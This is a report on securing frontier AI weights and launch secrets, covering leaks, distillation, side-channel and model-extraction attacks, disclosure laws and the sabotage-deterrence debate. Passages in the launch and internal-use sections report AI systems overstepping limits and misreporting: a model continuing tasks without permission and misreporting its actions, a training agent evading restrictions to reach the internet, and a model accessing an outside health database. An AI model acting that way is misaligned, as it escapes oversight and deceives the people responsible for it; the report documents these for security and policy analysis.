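*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, is more hopeful. It calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because a file of several terabytes is too large for anyone to memorize or pass on in conversation, and is harder to send out unnoticed than an idea. RAND argues that many engineers need to know how a model is designed, but most people who use the weights never need to read them. A developer can therefore withhold the file from nearly all its staff without stopping their work.

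Model weights are too large to pass on in conversation and, with good network limits, very slow to copy out over a network. Such limits can stretch the transfer from 2.2 hours to 20 years, and no rule about private conversation could slow the spread of an idea by as much. But size offers little protection against someone in the building, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. RAND's level 3 therefore includes hourly searches for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorized devices, and level 4 keeps phones and USB sticks away from the machines.

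The benefit of size also depends on security work that many sites haven't done. IAPS warns that AI data centers aren't on track to be secure against the most capable states. It lists several routes by which a stolen file could leave, including the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, and hidden channels. A limit on the main network doesn't restrict the other two. The developer, the landlord and the equipment makers often split responsibility, so each may assume that another has secured these routes.

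### How weights have leaked

In 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is LLaMA, whose weights Meta had given only to researchers whose applications it approved. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, the files appeared on a public file-sharing network. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 GB, which can be sent in about 17 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating.

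In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He described the leaked copy as a compressed version of an older model.

In both cases, the copies seem to have come from people the developer had allowed to have them, so hiding the data centers or the file names would have made no difference. The developers could have kept more control by letting outsiders use the model without giving them the weights.

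Mensch also said that the leaked copy had a *watermark*, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the copy. Brown and colleagues tested such marks and found that they require few resources and are reasonably robust. If each partner's copy has a different mark, the developer can find out whose copy leaked, but can't use the mark to get the file back. Partners may be more careful if they know a leak can be traced to them.

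Later public cases have mostly involved use of a model rather than possession of its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. The outsiders could use the model, but the report didn't say they had its weights. Anthropic could still end their access by closing the accounts, an option Meta didn't have after LLaMA's weights leaked.

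Rivals can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own models on the answers it gives to customers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had done this on an industrial scale to American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

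Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese companies of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the exchanges produced about 64 GB of text, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights. The accusations come from a competitor, but they show why a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts, as RAND recommends.

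A model distilled from another model's answers typically performs much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues, so the weights are still worth guarding. But hiding or protecting the weights file cannot prevent distillation, because the developer itself sends the answers to customers.

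## Release dates and what a live service reveals

A developer can guard a model's weights, but to sell the model it has to let outsiders prepare for it and use it. In the weeks before a launch, the developer may test the model on outside users, add the model's name to its software, brief partners and write web pages. After the launch, customers can measure the answers they get, and anyone who controls part of the network can watch other people's encrypted traffic.

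### Traces before a launch

Developers test unreleased models on real users under made-up names, sometimes weeks before release. They use comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and users who noticed how good it was guessed that it came from OpenAI. Two models with similar names followed in early May. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, one of its researchers confirmed that one of these two had been a version of the new model. The made-up names hid very little, since anyone could judge the models by their answers.

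Model names next appear in software, because a company often adds a new model to its app before switching it on, and anyone can read the code that a web page sends to the browser. On April 10, 2025, the engineer Tibor Blaho found references to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a new version of the ChatGPT website, six days before their release. Names also leak through cloud companies' consoles, the control panels where customers choose a model. In November 2025, users of Google's console reported an entry for Gemini 3 Pro whose name ended in "11-2025". Google released the model on November 18.

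Partners need advance notice of a release to adapt their products, and they can also disclose it early by mistake. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, published a blog post describing four versions of GPT-5 hours before OpenAI presented the model on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had already told the public to expect an event that day, so the mistake did little harm.

### The Claude Mythos drafts

The exposure of Anthropic's drafts in March 2026 was more serious. The company's publishing software treated every uploaded file as public unless somebody marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported on March 26, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, that close to 3,000 unpublished files were in a store that anyone with some technical knowledge could search without logging in. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered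 the most capable it had trained. Anthropic closed the store after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked about it, and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its publishing software.

Many of the files were unused images, banners and logos, so the lapse was less serious than the number of files suggests. Anthropic said the material didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Anthropic has reason to play down the damage, but nothing in Nolan's account contradicts its statement.

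Even so, a few of the files were sensitive. Nolan (2026) later reported that the draft gave two internal names for the model, "Mythos" and "Capybara", so anyone who had seen one of them elsewhere could connect it with the other. Other files described an invitation-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies. Anthropic's chief executive planned to attend, so these files would have been more useful than the blog post to someone planning to follow him.

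After the leak, Anthropic confirmed it had begun testing the model with "early access customers", according to Fortune (2026). A thief could therefore learn that Anthropic had a very capable model, that it was unusually good at cybersecurity work, and that people outside the company could already use it.

Days after the first lapse, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Code like this can contain the names of unreleased models and features, so one mistake can expose names that a company has kept off its website for months.

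### Bets on launch dates

On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people can buy contracts that pay $1 if a company releases a model by a certain date. A price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. If the price rises to 60 cents in one afternoon without any news, the odds have moved from 1:4 to 3:2, as if traders had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. An analyst can't tell whether the buyer had inside knowledge or was just wealthy and optimistic, but she has a reason to look for other signs.

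In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Larger bets preceded the launch of OpenAI's web browser that October. Gizmodo reports that the data platform Unusual Whales found 13 wallets (accounts for holding cryptocurrency), all opened within 40 hours of the launch, whose owners had bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

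Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. This doesn't prove that 60 insiders were trading, because one person can open several wallets and a search done after the event will also find lucky bets. But at least one case was real. Semafor reported that OpenAI fired an employee for breaking its rule against betting on confidential information.

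A 40-hour warning is too short for most thefts, though a rival could use it to move its own announcement. A spy may be more interested in who placed the bets than in the price. Anyone can see the trades, and an intelligence service that traced a wallet to an employee would have found someone who breaks rules for money and has a secret to protect.

The largest known insider trading case at an AI company concerned search data rather than a model. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against the software engineer Michele Spagnuolo in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he used confidential Google data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025, risking about $2.75 million. He bet on who the most searched people of the year would be, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making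 over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The internal tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner, and he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. Google told CBS News that he had found marketing material with a tool "available to all employees". If the allegations are true, the banner and the certification didn't deter him. Limiting the tool to the people preparing the announcement would have removed the opportunity, but it would also have led to more requests for permission.

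Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others and found that hardly any had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson forbids any position connected to the company. A narrow rule leaves employees freer, but the employer has to prove what someone knew. A complete ban on bets about the company's own products is easier to enforce, and honest staff lose almost nothing by it. Neither rule stops an employee from tipping off a friend.

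### Keeping a launch quiet

*Separate code names* limit what outsiders can learn from a single leak. A developer can use one name in research, another in the app and a third with partners. Staff may then test or deliver the wrong model unless they can check the names in a protected register, like the one for neutral storage names. A document that contains two of the names also lets outsiders connect them, as Anthropic's draft did.

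*Publishing model names late* keeps them out of code that outsiders can read. The app can fetch its list of models from the developer's server each time it starts, and the server can add the new model at launch. Engineers then have fewer chances to test the public version, so a fault may first appear when millions of people are trying it.

*Access checks on draft content* take little effort and are only a small nuisance for people who publish web pages. Files should be private until someone decides to publish them, and a colleague outside the company's network should regularly try to open the drafts without a password. Nolan points out that AI coding tools have made it easier to search public data stores for forgotten files, so a developer can no longer assume that nobody is looking.

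*Small partner groups* reduce the number of people who could reveal a launch early. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of a leak and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the size of the group. Partners left out won't have their products ready on launch day, and fewer testers will find fewer faults. The developer should still include outside safety evaluators, because their findings may determine whether the launch goes ahead.

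With *staged access*, the developer gives the model to a few customers first and to others later. It can then fix faults and stop misuse while the number of users is manageable, but it earns less money at first. Staged access also does little for secrecy, since the early customers can have thousands of employees between them, as those with access to Mythos probably did. Anyone who wants to get at the model can also use the customers' names as a list of targets.

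These measures keep secret a release date that a company usually wants to publish soon anyway. Developers often announce a model early to reassure investors, stop customers from signing with a rival, or give other companies time to build products for it. An early announcement also lets a company describe a model in its own words before somebody finds the model's name in the company's code. Even when a developer says nothing, outsiders can guess a release date from its scheduled events. OpenAI, for example, has previously unveiled products at its developer conference (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

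A spy gains more from learning that a finished model exists, and who can use it, than from learning its launch date. A developer with limited time should therefore protect the list of early users before removing text strings in the app that could reveal the date.

### A launch that didn't happen

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, discussed the reasons on the record, so this was a disclosure rather than a leak. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued a task without asking for permission, or misreported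 its own actions.

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had paused, shelved or scrapped the release, and none gave a new date. The difference matters to anyone forecasting the next launch because a paused model may still be released. A rival that had correctly discovered the October plan would have prepared for a launch that didn't happen.

Rivals learned from the disclosure about a model they couldn't try, including some of its weaknesses. The public also learned why the company had held the model back, which nobody could have known from a canceled release date alone.

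### Use inside the company

A developer can use a finished model for its own work for months without leaving most of these traces. Staff reach the model through internal tools, so its name needn't appear in public code. No partner needs a briefing, and there is no launch date to bet on. The model can run in data halls that already serve customers, where outsiders would have trouble telling internal use from ordinary requests.

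Rivals can misjudge a developer's progress if they rely on release dates. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in June, but one finished its model in January and the other in May. Anyone who compares the releases will think the companies are level, although the first is four months ahead and has had that much longer to use its model in research. A government that relies on public releases to judge how close a race is would make the same mistake.

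Unreleased models also matter to the public because customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model they can't use, and the standards for internal use may be lower. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so the company might shelve a release that misses that bar and still use the model internally.

Internal models sometimes come to light because they act on systems outside the company. On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. The company disclosed the incident on September 25 and said the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, revealing that it had at least one other unreleased model in development. It also stopped its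 most powerful models from using tools, so it had presumably been running some of them with tools. Rai mentions a separate case in which an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. The owner of an outside system may notice the access before the developer discloses it.

A developer can keep its internal use of models secret from thieves and still tell regulators and outside evaluators which models its staff use, for what work and since when. It can do this before a release brings publication duties.

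### Reading topics from encrypted traffic

Once a service is live, its encrypted traffic can reveal something about customers' conversations. Most chat services *stream* their answers, which means they send each token as soon as the model has produced it, so that the user can start reading. As with a weights file, encryption hides the content but not the size. It makes each message longer only by a fixed amount:

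encrypted size = original size + constant

A longer token therefore makes a larger packet, so an observer who sees the sequence of packets learns the pattern of word lengths. The observer can also time the gaps between packets. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government can record packet sizes and timing.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether programs could recognize the topic of a request to a language model from packet sizes and timing alone. Both work at Microsoft, which runs such services and fixes their faults. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to a model 100 times and mixed these 10,000 requests with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random to make every request unique, so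 that a service wouldn't reuse a stored answer. They then trained the programs and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

McDonald and Bar Or did this with 28 models. They used a score that is high only if a program finds most of the conversations on the topic and raises few false alarms. For 17 of the models, the best program scored above 97%. They write that all 17 were above 98%, but only 13 reach that figure in their detailed results. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and lower still for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%, which means their conversations were harder to identify.

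A spy who monitors a whole network has a harder task, because very few conversations will be about the topic she is looking for. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well a program would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they project that it could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is much less certain than it sounds, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about it. For several models, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% if the program has to find half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would cause exactly that fall, so the test sets were probably about that size. If a program raises no false alarms in 2,300 attempts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in about 770. At that rate, a spy who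 found 20% of the conversations would get about 65 false alarms for each correct one.

Real attackers, however, could do better in some ways. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with one model, the attack kept improving as they used more of the data. They tested only single questions. An observer would get more data from a long conversation, and could also wait until the same customer had triggered several alarms.

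### Padding, batching and false packets

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defenses on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that were hardest to protect.

| Defense | How it works | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds meaningless text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing unchanged |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
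| False packets | Adds fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

They tested padding on Microsoft's live version of the model and simulated the other two defenses with recorded traffic. For most of the other models they tried, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of five arrives every tenth of a second, a delay that a reader would hardly notice.

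Batching doesn't always work so well, though. Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, but the best program still scored 91% on it. Amazon's Nova Pro sent tokens one by one yet was among the most resistant models, so other features of a service must matter too.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. The internet company Cloudflare had used it since 2024, when other researchers showed that token lengths could help reconstruct an answer's text. Some providers declined to change anything, and others never replied. The scores for all 28 models predate the fixes, so they don't describe the services customers use now.

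McDonald and Bar Or think padding has probably made the attack impractical with current methods. A provider could get stronger protection by sending same-sized packets at a fixed rate, but this would slow down answers and use more bandwidth. A customer who has especially sensitive questions and is willing to wait could use a service that sends the whole answer at once. An observer would then see only the answer's length and how long it took.

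This side channel mainly threatens customers. It would matter to the developer if an observer could tell what its staff or early testers were asking an unreleased model. But an attacker needs to train a program on many recordings of the model's traffic, and she can't easily get those recordings before she can use the model herself.

### Estimating a model's size

Customers can also learn about a model by studying its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the *width* of several commercial models, which is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. In its last step, a model multiplies these numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token it could produce next. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model with a width of 2,048 can produce at most 2,048 independent lists of scores, and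 every other list is a combination of those. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore find the width by counting the independent ones.

Services at the time gave customers enough information about the scores to reconstruct the lists. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final tables of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services returned, which made the attack harder but also removed functions useful to honest customers.

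An analyst who knows a model's width still has to guess the number of layers to estimate its size. A standard design has roughly 12 × number of layers × width² parameters, so a width of 2,048 means 1.2 billion parameters with 24 layers and 2.4 billion with 48. The final table is only a small part of the weights, and nobody can run the model with it alone.

Speed gives a rougher estimate of a model's size. To produce a token, the chips have to read from memory all the weights that the token needs. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB a second, so 16 of them can read about 54 TB a second. If a model has 1 TB of weights and needs all of them for every token, 16 H100s can send one customer at most about 54 tokens a second. If a customer measures 100 tokens a second, the model may be smaller, it may run on more chips, or each token may need only some of the weights, as in many modern designs. The service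 may also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large one then checks together, as some services do. A customer can infer even less from a slow answer, because the server may be busy.

A developer could hide these differences by slowing every answer to the same speed, but that would give customers a worse product to protect a number that rivals can estimate only roughly.

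## Legal duties to disclose, and the danger of alarming rivals

A developer may hide a training run from thieves and rivals, but it has to tell some authorities about its largest models. As of December 2026, the main duties come from the European Union's AI Act and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their confidentiality rules let the developer report information to officials without making it public. Foreign governments can't read those reports, so they have to guess what the developer is doing and may be wrong.

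### What the laws require

All four laws cover models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which is 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the three states. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a run on 100,000 of them passes the European threshold in three days and the American one in 29. A developer planning a 90-day run on that scale knows in advance that it will pass both.

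In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* links the early notice to the planning that large runs require, which includes allocating chips beforehand. The hypothetical developer could therefore have to notify the Commission before its March run begins. It must also keep technical documentation, including the training time and computation, and provide it on request. Officials who receive it must protect trade secrets.

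The European Commission explains that these rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duties are therefore less clear for a model the developer trains only for its own use than for one it intends to sell in Europe.

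The American laws deal with internal use directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a framework for managing such risks, including how it secures unreleased weights, and a report on each new model at release.

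New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of the text of California's law. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

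| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Main deadline | Two weeks to notify a model | 15 days after discovering a critical incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
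| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Incident and internal-risk reports exempt from public records requests | Same exemption | Same exemption, which also covers auditors' papers |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

All three states count unauthorized access to model weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that clause. Another clause, which doesn't require injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

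California also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the risk of critical incidents from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation.

The next table shows how a fact can reach an authority without becoming public.

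| Fact | Who learns it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| A planned model will pass the EU threshold | European Commission | The model's name on a list, if the Commission classifies it as a systemic risk |
| Catastrophic risk from a model used only inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing from the report |
| A critical incident | The state office | Anonymized, combined figures once a year |
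| Details of how the developer secures unreleased weights | Illinois's independent auditor, from 2028 | The framework, with sensitive parts blacked out |
| The developer's contacts for official inquiries | New York's new office | The developer's name, without the contact details |
| An employee's warning of catastrophic danger | California's attorney general | Anonymized, combined figures once a year |

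The state laws allow a developer to redact text only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the four laws requires it to publish the building where a training run takes place or the date the run starts.

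### When a regulator's files are the target

The state offices are too new to have a track record with these reports, but other regulators have lost secrets. In 2016 hackers got into the system companies use to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the commission, traders used unpublished earnings results that the hackers had taken.

Each office that receives a report holds another copy that thieves could steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 10% chance each year of getting a particular risk summary from the developer's own systems, and an independent 2% chance of getting it from each of three state offices. The offices raise the total risk of theft from 10% to about 15% a year. A thief who breaks into one of them may also find the reports of every other large developer.

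Much of what the offices hold would be of little use to a thief. New York's register consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no law requires developers to submit the weights. The internal risk summaries are more valuable, because a spy could learn from one that an unreleased model exists, that staff are using it, and perhaps that it is good at hacking. An incident report could describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

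Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's secure online portal for incident reports and internal-use reports. The law restricts access to the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". But state officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and each recipient then has a copy to protect. California's officials must "strongly consider" the security risks before forwarding a report, while New York's officials may consider them but don't have to.

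Illinois's audit is a better model for the most sensitive material. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the state receives a redacted report. The developer may require her to read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. She can therefore check the details without another office storing them, although officials have to rely on her judgment. The risk of theft is a good reason to send short summaries and arrange such visits, but it doesn't justify omitting a fact that the law requires developers to disclose.

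### Deterrence by sabotage

These reports help an American or European authority but do not reassure a government in Beijing or Moscow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival governments will threaten to sabotage AI projects they fear. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

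The argument starts from *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such an AI might be able to dominate every other state. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome threatens rival states, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A government that expects rivals to interfere has less reason to start such a project.

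States escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Stealing weights belongs to the second stage. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on preventive attacks.

Rivals therefore have to see each other's progress. A state that can't tell when a project becomes dangerous can't threaten it at the right time, and it may attack a data center that only runs models for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that would prevent such mistakes. They compare the inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. They also want data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

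They oppose fortifying the largest data centers, because a state that could protect its project from attack might feel free to continue it. Moving one underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and they think even rumors of such a plan could frighten rivals. Emirati officials are considering underground halls for the Stargate campus in response to Iranian drones, but a larger power might think the halls had a different purpose.

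### False alarms and missed advances

In a guest article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't see each other's progress well enough for this to work. He says American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is about to pull ahead, and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might overlook a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first.

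Besides the DeepSeek surprise, Arnold points out that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that they would have to watch more than a dozen laboratories, some with several sites. Spying also causes tension, because a government can't easily tell whether a spy wants to measure its progress or steal its methods. A state that fears a sudden breakthrough may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may decide to attack first.

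The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, has a more basic objection. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing a red line, and that line must be easy to monitor and easy to communicate. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must outweigh the gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

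Hendrycks's example of a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. MIRI thinks that line comes too late, because a state might have little time to react. A developer could also approach it in steps so small that no single step justifies an attack. An earlier line based on a model's abilities would be hard to monitor, since even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and its abilities can grow after training.

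MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when the threat applies. Sabotage might also only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises that the essay's author took part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though the essay acknowledges that the sample is small. MIRI instead proposes setting red lines at things outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, and stopping advanced development before it reaches the dangerous stage.

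Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to both sets of objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They answer the claim that a recursion could be over in days or weeks by citing projections of months to years. They also doubt that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

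Their reply to Arnold blames a different cause for the problem he raised but doesn't solve it. A government that can't see a rival's work clearly may still misread a chip purchase and order an attack. They also only partly resolve the circularity MIRI identified. States could start with vague threats and ordinary espionage and work toward inspections, but the first threats would rest on the weakest information. The magazine that ran the reply also published Arnold's criticism, but it isn't a neutral judge of the dispute because Hendrycks edits it and his center funds it.

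### Does secrecy invite an attack?

Suppose a rival government thinks there is some chance, *p*, that a project is a bid for dominance. Attacking a harmless project would cost it *A*, in retaliation and lost trade. Failing to stop a real bid would cost it *B*. If an attack is sure to succeed, the government gains by attacking when

p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B)

If *B* is nine times *A*, the government attacks at any probability above 10%. It may find secrecy suspicious because it expects real bids to be three times as likely as harmless projects to be secret. An inspection, if there is one, detects 95% of real bids and wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects. These numbers are invented, but they show how the government's initial belief affects the result.

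| What the rival learns | Belief if it starts at 5% | Belief if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5%, no attack | 20%, attack |
| The project is secret, which it finds suspicious | 14%, attack | 43%, attack |
| An inspection finds no bid | 0.3%, no attack | 1%, no attack |
| An inspection reports a bid | 50%, attack | 83%, attack |

Secrecy protects a project only if the rival starts out relaxed and doesn't find the secrecy suspicious. In every other case, a harmless project is safer if it is inspected, despite the 5% chance of a false accusation.

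Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to be alarmed already, as in the right-hand column, so they think secrecy makes an attack more likely. Arnold objects that inspection may be too inaccurate to reassure a rival. If it found only 60% of real bids and wrongly accused 40% of harmless projects, a rival that initially saw a 20% chance of a real bid would still see a 14% chance after a reassuring result, and would attack anyway. Inspection this poor is little better than guessing, though better inspection could prevent the attack. Arnold also thinks a state could rationally hide its progress to avoid sabotage, even though this would make the system less stable.

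If sabotage is less effective, as MIRI suspects, the threshold for attacking is higher. For example, if an attack prevents only a third of the harm from a real bid, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and a rival that sees a 20% chance of such a bid holds back. Secrecy is then less dangerous, but only because the deterrent is weaker. The threshold is lower for covert sabotage, which has smaller downsides for the attacker, so a secret project might avoid a missile strike but still be hacked. MIRI's own plan depends on counting chips and large sites, so secrecy about those would damage it most.

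Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a hidden, heavily defended race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, protecting weights well could itself alarm rivals. Weights should still be protected, since criminals could steal them too, but the risk of alarm gives governments a reason to offer such countries some of the benefits of AI, an approach MIRI thinks worth studying.

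A project's purpose and scale are what alarm a rival. A developer can describe its largest projects in general terms, after consulting its government, and still keep its weights, methods, dates and power layout secret. This would reveal less than the developer might think, because satellites already show rivals roughly how large its sites are.

### False signals and decoys

A developer might spread false information instead of withholding true information. It could announce the wrong month for a training run, understate a model's abilities, or equip an empty building to look like a training site. Military planners use such tricks to make an enemy waste an attack. If a saboteur has one attempt and can't tell a real site from three fakes, the chance of attacking the real one falls from 100% to 25%.

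A convincing fake data center is expensive, however. It needs working cooling equipment, and its electricity use must look plausible to anyone with a source at the utility. Even a partial imitation would tie up equipment and a grid connection that the developer could use. It would also have to mislead permit officials, neighbors and lenders, who are not involved in the developer's conflict with the saboteur.

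A government that believes all four sites are real will think the developer has four times its actual computing capacity. Under MAIM, that could make a target of a project that had worried nobody. Decoys meant to protect the real site could therefore provoke an attack on several sites, which would also endanger the staff and neighbors of the fake ones.

Lies that understate progress carry the opposite risk. AI Frontiers gives the example of China releasing false information, perhaps with the help of AI, to seem less advanced than it is. The lie might prevent sabotage while the United States believed it, but if American officials discovered it, they would wonder what else China was hiding.

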